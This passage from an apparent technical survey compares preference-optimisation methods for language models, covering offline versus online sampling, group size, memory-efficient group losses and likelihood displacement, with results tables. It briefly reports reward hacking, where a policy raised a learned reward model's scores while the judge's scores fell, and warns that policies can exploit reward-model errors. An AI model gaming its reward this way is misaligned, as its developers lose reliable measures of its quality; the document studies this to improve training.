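| Squared error, 4 | 60.1 | 63.8 | 76.1 | 73.4 |
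| *Online* | | | | |
| Softmax, 4 | 78.6 | 77.9 | 85.7 | 85.5 |
| Squared error (RLOO), 4 | 77.9 | 74.8 | 78.5 | 76.1 |
| *Online, learned reward model* | | | | |
| Softmax, 4 | 57.3 | 58.5 | 52.9 | 52.2 |
| Squared error (RLOO), 4 | 57.3 | 56.7 | 52.6 | 53.8 |

(KTO is a method that learns from answers labelled simply as good or bad.)

With the judge's own scores, online training beat offline training in all eight comparisons that matched loss and group size. For the 70-billion-parameter model with the softmax loss, the win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 81.0% to 85.5%. The online run processed at most 16,000 prompts, while the offline run made a full pass over 120,000, so the gain didn't come from seeing more prompts. The 70-billion-parameter results come from single runs, but the 8-billion-parameter results average three. For the smaller model, the softmax loss's win rate on AlpacaEval rose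 from 72.3% to 77.9%, a gain well outside the confidence intervals.

All the offline completions came from the initial policy, so the experiment measures the value of refreshing the samples as the policy changes. It doesn't show how completions from unrelated models, such as those in UltraFeedback, would have performed.

The softmax loss beat squared error in every setting that used the judge's scores. In online training with the softmax loss, average reward rose faster and the policy moved away from the reference more slowly. Several squared-error runs of the larger model crashed online. Offline, going from two completions to four raised win rates in four of the eight comparisons and lowered them in the other four. The choice of training prompts had a modest effect. For the smaller model with DPO, replacing real chat prompts with synthetic ones lowered the win rate on chat prompts from 70.5%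 to 67.3% but raised it on AlpacaEval from 71.6% to 73.3%.

The last two rows represent a developer who has labelled pairs but can't query the judge during training. Sun and colleagues trained a new reward model on the judge's pairs and used it for online training. For the larger model, the win rate on AlpacaEval fell to 52.2%, barely better than no training. The learned model's scores kept rising during training while the judge's fell, a case of reward hacking. Offline DPO, which used the same judge's labels directly, reached 82.2%. Errors in the learned model therefore lowered the win rate by about 30 points, far more than the gain from fresh samples. Sun and colleagues trained that reward model simply, with one pass over the data, so a better one might do much better.

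A test on a model that answers questions about images also shows how much the scoring matters. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) sampled completions from the model they were about to train and built DPO pairs in two ways. When they scored completions only by whether the final answer was correct, the average over three benchmarks fell from 81.14 to 75.82. When a judge scored each completion against a checklist written for that question, the average rose to 82.69.

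### Repeating the process in rounds

Between one fixed dataset and continuous sampling lies a compromise. The developer trains offline, lets the new policy write a new dataset, makes that policy the reference, and starts again. Sun and colleagues ran three such rounds offline and three online. AlpacaEval win rates against the original model were:

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
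| 8B, offline DPO | 68.6 | 81.2 | 84.5 |
| 70B, offline softmax | 79.3 | 88.1 | 92.2 |
| 70B, online softmax | 85.5 | 88.0 | 93.8 |

Online training led offline training by 6 points after the first round and by less than 2 after the third. Two offline rounds beat one online round. Bulk generation is also easier to spread over many machines, which makes repeated offline rounds attractive.

The rounds differed in more than their samples, however. In the offline runs, the second round used 100,000 new prompts, and the third combined 50,000 new ones with 50,000 old ones. Each reset of the reference also weakened the pull towards the original model, so part of the gain may come from moving further away from it. The reward model used in training still graded the outputs, so we can't tell from the win rates whether the policy was learning to exploit that model's errors.

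Training a policy on its own output can also be unstable. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that, with highly on-policy sampling and aggressive updates, repeated IPO can make the policy oscillate when preferences form a cycle, or collapse onto a few answers when preferences have a clear and consistent order. DPO behaves similarly. Milder settings guarantee convergence, so the penalty should be strong enough to keep the policy from moving too far in each round.

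### Samples that are slightly out of date

Even online training often uses completions from an older version of the policy. An *asynchronous* system keeps its hardware busy by generating completions and updating the policy at the same time. By the time the system trains on a completion, the policy may be several updates ahead of the version that generated it.

*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) measured the effect of staleness by limiting how many updates old a completion could be. Allowing older completions slowed early learning. Completions age both while they are being generated and while they wait to be used in training, and controlling the total delay improved results on mathematics while keeping most of the speed advantage. According to *Stale but Stable* (2026), GRPO's fixed clipping range becomes unreliable as completions age, and a narrower range for the stalest tokens makes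 training more stable. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) keeps GRPO's form but changes the weighting to limit the bias from old completions.

Another solution is to choose the reference so that no correction is necessary. OAPL, the method in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026), uses the old policy that wrote the completions as the reference, which makes $c_i$ zero. It then fits each log-ratio by squared error:

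$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_s(y_i\mid x)}\;\approx\;\frac{s_i}{\beta}-\log\Big(\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^G e^{s_j/\beta}\Big).$$

The average inside the logarithm includes completion $i$ itself, so the target never increases that completion's probability more than $G$-fold, however small $\beta$ is. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (2026) argues that similar caution explains why training on old samples works without importance weights. It finds that the policy these methods target is often more conservative than the exponential formula implies, especially for high-scoring answers and weak penalties. Its modified version of OAPL tolerated longer delays and was less sensitive to $\beta$. The drawback, as with GVPO's resets, is that nothing ties the policy to the original model.

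### One target for old, new and borrowed completions

Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization (CBPO), the method of Cheng and colleagues, keeps the original model as the reference and never discards a completion. Apart from a constant factor, its loss for a single completion is

$$\Big(\hat r_\theta(x,y)-s(x,y)+\beta\log\hat Z(x)\Big)^2,\qquad \hat Z(x)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{s(x,y_k)/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the penalty strength and $y_1,\dots,y_K$ are samples from the reference policy. Before training, the method draws 24 such samples per prompt, computes $\hat Z$ once and freezes it. It then trains on a growing pool that contains another model's demonstrations, right and wrong, along with the reference samples and everything the policy has written so far. The sampler's probabilities appear nowhere in the loss. They affect only which completions are in the pool and how often.

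Most earlier methods cancel $Z$ by comparing completions within a group. CBPO instead estimates $Z$, which lets it use completions one at a time. This also fixes the overall level of the implicit rewards, so the loss rises if all the completions become less probable together. The average $\hat Z$ is unbiased, but its logarithm is too low on average because the logarithm is concave. Cheng and colleagues bound this bias by $\sigma^2/2K$ for their rewards, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $e^{s/\beta}$ under the reference policy.

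The bias can be large on hard prompts. Suppose the reference policy is right 5% of the time, with scores of 1 and 0 and the default $\beta=0.2$. The true $\log Z$ is 2.12, while the estimate from 24 samples averages 1.66. The bound allows an error of 21.5, which is too loose to help much here. In 29% of cases, none of the 24 samples is correct and the estimate is 0. The loss then pushes the policy to make every correct answer $e^5\approx148$ times as probable, which is impossible because their total probability would be 7.4.

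The experiments suggest that this error lowers accuracy. With the training completions held fixed, increasing the number of samples used to compute $\hat Z$ from 8 to 32 raised average accuracy from 42.4% to 45.3%.

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters on about 16,000 mathematics problems. They compared CBPO with the best alternative for each kind of data. The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks:

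| Training data | 1.7B, best alternative | 1.7B, CBPO | 8B, best alternative | 8B, CBPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored completions only | 37.0 | 38.3 | 61.9 | 62.7 |
| Current policy's samples | 41.4 | 41.8 | 67.7 | 68.5 |
| Reference samples, current and old samples | 42.3 | 42.7 | 69.2 | 69.3 |
| Demonstrations and policy samples | 43.1 | 44.6 | 70.5 | 72.8 |

The more varied the data, the better the results. A second comparison on the smaller model shows that the data account for nearly all of CBPO's lead over the usual two-stage recipe, which imitates good demonstrations and then switches to reinforcement learning:

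| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two-stage recipe | 42.24 |
| CBPO, same correct demonstrations and fresh samples | 42.37 |
| Adding wrong demonstrations | 42.70 |
| Adding the reference samples | 43.08 |
| Keeping all old samples | 44.57 |

CBPO's loss gains only 0.13 points when it uses the same kinds of data as the two-stage recipe. It is valuable because it can also use data the other methods throw away. Old samples contributed most. Among those more than 16 policy versions old, the useful ones were those the current policy still fitted badly.

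These small differences are hard to judge because the reported variation between training runs is implausibly low. On AIME 2025, with 30 problems and 32 attempts at each, the standard deviation over five runs is about 0.05 points, or half a correct answer in 960 attempts. Random sampling alone would normally cause more variation.

Cheng and colleagues also trained the smaller model for general chat, using a learned reward model. The smaller model scored 6.91 on MT-Bench with CBPO and 6.35 with PPO, and its win rate on the second version of Arena-Hard was 8.1% with CBPO and 7.5% with PPO. The models trained on mathematics largely kept their other abilities, with scores for coding, instruction following and science questions falling by at most 0.51 points.

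### Which completions to use

A developer with a strong reward model, or a program that checks answers, should sample from the current policy. Sun and colleagues recommend online training with the softmax loss in repeated rounds. If generation during training is too slow, two or three offline rounds achieve most of the gain. Old samples are worth keeping if the loss has a target that doesn't depend on which model generated them, as in CBPO, or if it compares completions only within a group.

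When the only feedback is human labels, the current policy should still generate the answers that people compare, but the labels should train the policy directly. Sun and colleagues recommend several offline rounds, each with new labels, and note that Meta aligned Llama 3 this way. Online training against a reward model learned from the same labels is risky until that model has proved accurate on the current policy's answers, not just on those in its training data.

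Without a way to score new answers, a developer with a fixed dataset can only train offline. DPO or a softmax loss over whole groups is then safer than weighted fine-tuning, because an unknown sampler changes the weighting in these two losses but not their target. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (2026) tested five language models and divides alignment into an early stage, in which diverse answers help most, and a later stage that needs high-quality answers. If the stored answers are varied, a developer who later gains access to a good reward model can therefore train on them first and switch to the policy's own samples once progress slows.

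## Choosing the number of completions per prompt

With the softmax and squared-error losses, the best policy is the same whether groups contain 2 completions or 32, because the target gap between any two completions doesn't depend on group size. The group size $G$ does affect how quickly and steadily training approaches that policy, and how much compute it uses.

### What a larger group buys

Suppose 10% of a policy's answers to a prompt are good. A group then contains at least one good answer with probability $1-0.9^G$. The other two columns assume normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, and $\tau=1$:

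| $G$ | Chance of at least one good answer | Average top score, above the mean | Typical error in estimating $Z(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 0.56 | 93% |
| 8 | 57% | 1.42 | 46% |
| 32 | 97% | 2.07 | 23% |

If none of the completions sampled for a prompt is good, the policy can only learn to prefer the less bad ones. If completions are scored only as right or wrong, they all get the same score, so the policy learns nothing from them at first.

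A better top answer helps even when training uses only two of the completions. When Xiao and colleagues trained with DPO on the best and worst of five samples instead of two, the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 31.9% to 45.2% for the Llama instruct model, but only from 15.1% to 16.0% for the Mistral base model. Further samples add less. In *DCRM* (2025), a paper on choosing good pairs, going from five samples to eight raised a Llama 2 model's length-corrected score from 22.4 to 23.4. *DCRM* suggests that a single source model can supply only limited variety.

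The error in estimating $Z(x)$ matters only for methods that use the estimate, such as EXO and CBPO, because $Z(x)$ cancels in the softmax loss. Halving the error takes four times as many completions. At $\tau=0.5$, the error would still be 129% with 32 completions.

### The cost of generation and training

Generation usually takes the most time in online training. Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2026), in *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds*, found that it took at least half the training time for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Above a certain batch size, generation time grew in proportion to the number of completions.

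Below that size, extra completions take less time each. To produce each token, the hardware must read the model's weights from memory, and it can use one read for many completions at once. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, measured this at Tencent on fixed hardware. Collecting four times as many completions took 1.74 times as long in their PPO runs and 2.93 times as long in their GRPO runs. The time for a weight update, however, roughly doubled when the batch doubled, from 101 to 209 seconds.

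Scoring adds at least one reward-model pass per completion. In offline training, the developer generates and scores the completions only once, but each epoch still takes $G$ times as much compute as training on one completion per prompt.

### Why group losses run out of memory

To compute a gradient, the training program runs the model forward and then works backwards through its layers. The backward pass needs the *activations*, the intermediate values that the forward pass produced for every token. In a group loss, the gradient for one completion depends on the implicit rewards of the others. A straightforward implementation therefore runs all $G$ completions forward and keeps their activations until it has computed the shared loss, so activation memory grows in proportion to $G$.

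GroupDPO, the method of Leng and colleagues, avoids this with the chain rule. The gradient of any group loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L=\sum_{i=1}^{G}c_i\,\nabla_\theta\hat r_i,\qquad c_i=\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\hat r_i},$$

and only the plain numbers $c_i$ depend on the whole group. The program can compute them first:

1. Run the policy on every completion without storing activations, and compute the implicit rewards.
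2. Compute the coefficients $c_i$. For the softmax loss, these are $p_i-q_i$.
3. Run the policy again on one completion at a time, using $c_i\hat r_i$ as its loss with $c_i$ held constant. Add the resulting gradient to a running total and discard the activations.
4. Update the weights and return to step 1 with the next batch.

Partway through training, the substitute loss in the four-score example was $-0.255\,\hat r_1+0.024\,\hat r_2+0.106\,\hat r_3+0.126\,\hat r_4$. Its gradient equals the true loss's gradient only at the current weights, so the program must recompute the coefficients after every update. The value of the substitute loss doesn't measure progress, so a developer should log the true loss from the first pass instead. The method works with Adam and other optimisers that use only the gradient, but an optimiser that also uses curvature could behave differently.

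Leng and colleagues compare three ways to compute a loss that applies DPO to every pair of a good and a bad answer. Let $C(T)$ be the cost of running the model on one completion of $T$ tokens, and suppose half the group is good:

| Implementation | Time per group | Activation memory |
|---|---|---|
| All completions together | $O(G\,C(T)+G^2)$ | grows with $G$ |
| One pair at a time | $O(G^2\,C(T))$ | about constant |
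| Two passes | $O(G\,C(T)+G^2)$ | about constant |

A group of 16 contains 64 such pairs, so the middle method processes 128 completions instead of 16. The $G^2$ term in the other rows is arithmetic on the implicit rewards and takes almost no time. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the extra forward pass should add about a third to the computation, or a quarter if the program already recomputes activations to save memory. In tests on a single 80-gigabyte GPU, processing all completions together often ran out of memory with large groups or long answers. The two-pass version used nearly the same memory at every group size and was somewhat slower.

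GRPO doesn't have this problem. It fixes the advantages before the update, so each completion already has its own separate loss.

### Groups of 16 against single pairs

Leng and colleagues' offline tests, which compared groups of eight good and eight bad answers with single pairs, drew the answers from 16 models of very different sizes. The four group losses were:

- *All pairs* averages the DPO loss over every good-bad pair.
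- *Margin* applies DPO to the difference between the two sets' mean implicit rewards.
- *MPO* raises the good set's total share of $p$.
- *One against all bad* compares each good answer with all the bad ones together.

The table shows averages over all benchmarks. The 32-billion-parameter model used groups of eight.

| Model | Before | DPO, random pair | DPO, best and worst | Group losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
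| Gemma 3, 4B | 27.9 | 32.8 | 31.7 | 31.8 to 32.8 |
| Olmo 3, 7B | 39.0 | 48.5 | 50.5 | 50.9 to 52.0 |
| Olmo 3.1, 32B | 47.3 | 56.5 | 58.4 | 57.5 to 59.6 |

Pairing the best completion with the worst is the fairer baseline because developers often build pairs that way. The group losses beat this baseline by 0.4 to 1.5 points on the 7-billion-parameter model. On the largest model, two group losses did better than the baseline, one tied with it and one did worse. Using the best-and-worst pair achieved more than half of the best group loss's gain on both Olmo models.

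Most of the improvement was in mathematics. For the largest model, the mathematics average rose from 52.8 with a random pair to between 57.7 and 59.8. On the other benchmarks, three of the four group losses scored below DPO's 59.0. Every method trained on the same number of prompts, so the groups of 16 used eight times as many completions as the pairs. The experiment therefore shows that using stored completions is better than discarding them, but not that groups make better use of a fixed amount of computation.

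Changing the group size on the 7-billion-parameter model gave these averages:

| Completions | All pairs | Margin | MPO | One against all bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (DPO) | 48.5 | 48.5 | 48.5 | 48.5 |
| 4 | 50.6 | 45.4 | 49.4 | 50.9 |
| 8 | 51.7 | 49.8 | 50.9 | 51.8 |
| 16 | 52.0 | 51.2 | 51.7 | 50.9 |

With the all-pairs loss, successive doublings of the number of completions per prompt added 2.1, 1.1 and 0.3 points. The margin loss appears to keep benefiting from larger groups for longer, but its runs with smaller groups used $\beta=15$, a value at which ordinary DPO scored only 43.3. Part of its improvement may therefore be because this $\beta$ suits only large groups.

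### The likelihood term

All these results include an extra term, $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ averaged over the tokens of the good answers, which trains the policy to imitate them. Without it, the group losses failed badly. These are the averages for the 7-billion-parameter model at $\beta=2$:

| Loss | Without the term, best checkpoint | Without the term, end of training | With the term, end of training |
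|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random pair | 45.8 | 45.6 | 48.3 |
| All pairs | 45.7 | 11.3 | 52.0 |
| Margin | 42.2 | 2.1 | 47.8 |
| MPO | 42.7 | 4.5 | 51.2 |
| One against all bad | 46.1 | 8.8 | 50.0 |

A loss on relative probabilities allows every completion in the group to become less likely, and the extra term opposes this. Training only on the good answers gave an average of 42.7, so imitation can't explain the whole gain. But without the term, even the best checkpoints show no clear advantage for groups over DPO, so the benefit of groups in this experiment depended on combining them with the term.

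The term also trains the policy to copy the good answers as well as rank them, so the policy no longer converges to the optimal one for reward minus a KL penalty. Developers who add the term gain stability but lose the proof of optimality.

### Why NVIDIA found no gain

Sun and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they went from two completions to four in offline training. The small group size probably doesn't explain this, since the all-pairs loss in GroupDPO improved most with the same increase. Several other differences between the two studies could matter.

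Sun and colleagues sampled all completions from one model, whereas GroupDPO's offline experiment used completions from 16 models. Extra completions from the same model resemble those already in the group, so training on them probably helps less. GroupDPO's results fit this explanation. In its online experiment, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model generated all eight completions for each mathematics problem, and the group losses averaged 46.6 to 47.6, which is 0.9 to 1.9 points above DPO. In the offline experiment on the 7-billion-parameter model, the group losses beat DPO in mathematics by 4.6 to 6.1 points. The two experiments used different models and prompts, so the comparison is only suggestive.

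NVIDIA's pairs were also better than random ones because they always included the highest-scoring completion, so DPO had already benefited from the extra sampling. NVIDIA's losses also had no likelihood term, and its evaluation measured reward on chat prompts, whereas most of GroupDPO's gains were in mathematics. No experiment changes these factors one at a time. Adding the likelihood term to NVIDIA's four-completion runs would be a good first test because it would take little compute.

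### Group size with fresh samples

*Listwise Policy Optimization* compared LPO with GRPO on arithmetic puzzles, using groups of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 completions per prompt. Both versions of LPO were competitive with GRPO at every group size, and their lead was largest in small groups. The reverse-KL version was more accurate in single attempts, while the forward-KL version's chance of solving a puzzle within 64 attempts improved more as group size increased.

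The paper attributes LPO's lead in small groups to its efficient use of samples, but the initial updates don't support this at $G=2$. Whenever the two completions' scores differ, GRPO's first push on the better one is +0.50, and forward KL's at the same temperature is +0.38. These pushes differ by the same constant factor on every prompt, which makes little difference with Adam. Reverse KL's first push doesn't differ from GRPO's even by a constant factor. Any real advantage at $G=2$ must therefore come from later updates on the same samples.

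### More completions or more prompts

A developer who can afford $N$ completions per update can spend them on more prompts or on larger groups. Write $P$ for the number of prompts, so $N=PG$. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) analyses this choice by showing that GRPO's gradient is a *U-statistic*, an average over all pairs in a sample. Without the division by the standard deviation, and with leave-one-out means, the gradient for one prompt is

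$$\frac{1}{G(G-1)}\sum_{i<j}(s_i-s_j)\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x)\big].$$

The standard variance formula for such averages gives the mean squared error of the whole update:

$$\frac1P\left(c_1+\frac{c_2}{G}+\frac{c_3}{G(G-1)}\right)=\frac1N\left(c_1G+c_2+\frac{c_3}{G-1}\right).$$

Here $c_1$ measures how much the true gradient varies between prompts, $c_2$ measures the randomness of the completions, and $c_3$ measures the extra noise from estimating the average score within the group. The error is smallest at

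$$G^*=1+\sqrt{c_3/c_1}.$$

If $c_2$ and $c_3$ are both 49 times $c_1$, the best group size is $G=8$. The error is 56% higher than this minimum at $G=2$ and 29% higher at $G=32$, but only 7 or 8% higher at $G=4$ and $G=16$, so a rough choice is good enough. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes the formula practical by estimating $c_3/c_1$.

Li and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this flat minimum. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with either 128 prompts and $G=8$ or 64 prompts and $G=16$, then repeated the comparison with twice as many prompts. In each comparison, the two runs learned at about the same rate per completion. They counted only the completions left after filtering out flat groups, so the comparison omits one benefit of larger groups, which is that they are flat less often.

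The total batch size mattered more. With $G=8$, raising the number of prompts from 128 to 1,024 cut the time to reach a target accuracy from 11.9 to 8.4 hours, but raising it to 2,048 increased the time to 14.7 hours. The faster runs needed a higher learning rate, which Li and colleagues increased in proportion to the square root of the batch size. When they doubled the batch without changing the learning rate, training needed 67% more completions to reach the target.

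### When much larger groups pay off

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, found that the best group size $G$ can be far above 16. They used about 120,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning with three models, varying $G$ from 8 to 2,048 on problems with checkable answers. Small groups learned fastest at first but levelled off early, so the best $G$ rose with the total compute budget. On 6,000 problems that the starting model solved 30 to 60% of the time, the best $G$ rose to 512, and larger groups gave no added benefit. On problems the starting model almost never solved, the best $G$ was smaller, because large groups used many completions on problems that remained unsolved.

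The formula for $G^*$ does not depend on the budget $N$, so the theory predicts no such rise. But the formula describes the noise in a single update, while Cheng and colleagues measured the result of a whole run. They attribute the difference to interference between problems, where an update that helps with one problem can harm performance on another. At equal compute, runs with $G=8$ left more problems unsolved than runs with $G=128$, even on the easier set.

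Repeated training on the same problems also affects the best group size. At 8,192 completions per update, a run with $G=8$ uses 1,024 problems per update and goes through all 6,000 in six updates. With $G=512$, it uses 16 problems per update and takes 375 updates. Cheng and colleagues found that many problems per batch led to overfitting in long runs. They recommend more problems per batch for runs that are short or can't revisit their problems, and larger groups for long runs that can. With only 500 problems, the best group size stopped rising at 256.

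These results are weak guidance for aligning a chat model. Completions in a small group all get the same reward much more often when rewards are 0 or 1 than when a reward model gives graded scores, and chat prompts are usually plentiful. Eight completions per prompt is a more sensible starting point for chat models, with larger groups if more samples still raise the top score.

### Giving some prompts more completions

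The groups in a batch can differ in size. With right-or-wrong scores, a prompt the model solves with probability $s$ gives a flat group, in which all scores are equal, with probability $s^G+(1-s)^G$. At $G=8$, this is below 1% for $s=0.5$ but 92% for $s=0.99$. According to *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026), flat groups often make up most of a batch. Its method, SARA, samples one prompt after another and stops early on those whose first answers suggest the group will be flat.

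VIGOR, the method of Jiang and colleagues, samples completions in rounds. Every prompt starts with two completions. The half of the prompts with the highest score variance get four more, the top half of those get eight more, and the top half of those get 16 more. Half the prompts end up with 2 completions, a quarter with 6, an eighth with 14, and an eighth with 30, so the average is still eight.

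On mathematics, VIGOR needed up to 2.3 times fewer completions than GRPO to reach a target accuracy, and final accuracy improved by 0.5 to 1.3 points across four models. On a programming benchmark, the share of fully solved problems rose from 44.0% to 45.7%, averaged over three runs. Choosing prompts by variance worked better than choosing them by difficulty or at random, so the gain doesn't come only from using unequal group sizes.

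Other methods differ mainly in how they decide where the remaining completions should go:

| Method | How it allocates completions |
|---|---|
| Pilot-Commit | tests each prompt with a few samples, then skips the uninformative ones |
| HORA | samples every prompt equally at first, then gives each further completion to the prompt with the largest expected gain |
| VIP | predicts each prompt's success rate, then minimises the expected variance of the gradient |
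| AdaRoll-GRPO | solves an integer optimisation problem for each batch |

*Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) introduces Pilot-Commit and reports that it reaches a target accuracy with up to 1.9 times fewer completions than GRPO. HORA comes from *Where to Spend Rollouts* (2026), VIP from *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), and AdaRoll-GRPO from *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026).

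Adaptive sampling can bias a group's mean score. Suppose the model solves a problem 10% of the time, and VIGOR samples four more completions because one of the first two was correct and the other was wrong. The group of six then contains 1.4 correct answers on average, a success rate of 23%. Because this mean is too high, GRPO gives each correct answer a smaller advantage than it would with an unbiased mean. A developer could avoid this by using the first samples only to choose the group size and training on the later ones, but that wastes the first samples.

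Variance is also a less reliable guide when a reward model supplies the scores. A group of answers may have high variance because the answers differ in quality, or because the reward model gave one bad answer an extreme score of 20. VIGOR's rule would sample more answers in the second case too, even though the reward model is least accurate on those prompts. Capping extreme scores before computing the variance would reduce this risk.

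## What goes wrong and how to detect it

The loss can fall steadily during training while the model gets worse. The model may assign lower probability to the best answers, exploit errors in the reward model, produce answers that are too similar, or drift toward longer or shorter ones. The loss alone doesn't show these failures, and detecting each one takes a different measurement.

### When every answer becomes less likely

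The softmax loss constrains only the gaps between implicit rewards. The table shows two policies that fit the completions scoring 2, 1, 0 and −1 equally well, with $\beta=0.1$:

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ | $y_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ for both policies, equal to $q$ | 0.644 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.032 |
| Implicit reward, first policy | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Implicit reward, second policy | −1.5 | −2.5 | −3.5 | −4.5 |
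| Change in log-probability, second policy | −15 | −25 | −35 | −45 |

Both policies have $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)=0$, but the second generates the best answer about three million times less often than the reference policy does. The lost probability goes to completions that nobody sampled or scored.

Preference training can raise the probability of answers that were never in the data. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The only training pair ranks B above A. If A falls to 0.1 and B to 0.2, the model has learned the preference, but the probability of C has risen to 0.7.

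The literature calls this *likelihood displacement*. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reviews the explanations, several of which blame pairs whose two answers are similar. The mathematics of one DPO step shows why similarity matters. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. The step moves the weights along $g_w-g_l$, so to first order it changes the preferred answer's log-probability in proportion to

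$$\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l.$$

The preferred answer becomes less likely if the two answers' gradients point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient is larger. For example, if the preferred answer's gradient has length 1, the rejected answer's has length 2, and the cosine between them is 0.8, the preferred answer's log-probability changes by −0.6 and the rejected answer's by −2.4. The gap widens, which lowers the loss, but both answers become less likely. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) observed this spillover between similar answers in an experiment where raising the probability of a preferred answer also raised that of its paraphrases.

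A fall in the probability of a sampled answer can be correct, because the optimal policy may favour a better answer outside the group. Suppose an unsampled answer scores 3 and has a probability of 1% under the reference policy. At $\beta\tau=0.1$, the optimal policy makes $y_1$ at least 220 times less likely than it was under the reference policy. However, the loss does not ensure that the probability goes to better answers.

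Im and colleagues also found that a few tokens cause much of the fall in the likelihood of preferred answers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained with DPO, most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5, but the largest drop in a response was typically about 10. This helps explain why the model's answers can improve while that likelihood falls.

### Two remedies that add a term to the loss

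The simplest remedy is to add $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the good answers, the term that kept GroupDPO's group losses from collapsing. Im and colleagues propose a gentler one. Their method, N-DPO, penalises any change in the combined probability of the two answers:

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)^2,$$

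where $\bar\pi$ is the probability of an answer raised to the power of one over its length. In the example with A, B and C, keeping the total at 0.7 would give A 0.23 and B 0.47, with C unchanged.

They trained three models on UltraFeedback and measured length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 18.8 | 4.5 |
| DPO | 23.7 | 21.7 | 9.0 |
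| DPO with likelihood term | 20.1 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| N-DPO | 25.5 | 25.0 | 9.9 |

The likelihood term was essential in GroupDPO but severely hurt Llama's performance, probably because of the quality of the answers it copies. GroupDPO's good answers were those that a reward model scored highest among samples from several models, whereas many UltraFeedback answers come from older models that Llama 3.1 already surpassed. On knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, the term raised Mistral's average by 3.9 points and lowered OLMo's by 4.9. It therefore makes sense to add the term only when the good answers are better than what the policy already writes.

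### NCA: fitting absolute likelihoods

The second loss in Chen and colleagues' InfoNCA paper, called NCA, removes the freedom to shift all the implicit rewards together. Its derivation replaces the hidden completion with a simpler guessing game. Someone draws one completion, with equal chance, from either the optimal policy or the reference policy. At $\beta=1$, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it came from the optimal policy:

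$$P(\text{optimal}\mid x,y)=\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)+\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sigma\!\left(\frac{s(x,y)}{\tau}-\log Z(x)\right).$$

The policy's version of this probability is $\sigma(\hat r)$. Fitting one to the other, with $Z$ estimated from the group, gives the loss

$$\mathcal L_{\text{NCA}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left[q_i\log\sigma(\hat r_i)+\frac1G\log\sigma(-\hat r_i)\right].$$

The first term raises every implicit reward, most strongly for high scores, and the second lowers all of them. The push on completion $i$ is

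$$q_i-\left(q_i+\frac1G\right)\sigma(\hat r_i),$$

which is zero at $\hat r_i=\log(Gq_i)$. For the four-score example, the targets are 0.95, −0.05, −1.05 and −2.05. The gaps are the same as under the softmax loss, but the level is now fixed. The best answer's target can't be negative, because the largest $q_i$ is at least $1/G$.

At the start of training, NCA's pushes are exactly half of InfoNCA's. Once the level drifts, the two losses differ by more than this factor of two. For the second policy in the first table, InfoNCA's pushes are all zero, while NCA pushes the four completions up by 0.48, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.03.

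Because NCA fixes the level, an error in estimating $Z$ changes the target itself, whereas in the softmax loss it changes only the weight of a group. The target can't exceed $\log G$, however good the answer is. With two completions and a fixed label, the winner's target is $\log 2\approx0.69$, and the loser has no finite target. The optimality proof requires $\beta=1$, since with any other value the target probabilities don't in general add up to 1.

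Chen and colleagues compared NCA with DPO on UltraInteract, a set of answer pairs for reasoning problems. The averages cover eight tests of reasoning, mathematics and coding:

| Model | Before | DPO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

The preferred answers became less likely with DPO and more likely with NCA. Chen and colleagues suggest that this matters most in reasoning, where the preferred answer is often the only correct one. The comparison is clearer for the larger model, because it had already learned to imitate UltraInteract's preferred answers. The smaller model had not, so part of its gain may come from imitating them, which NCA allows and DPO doesn't encourage.

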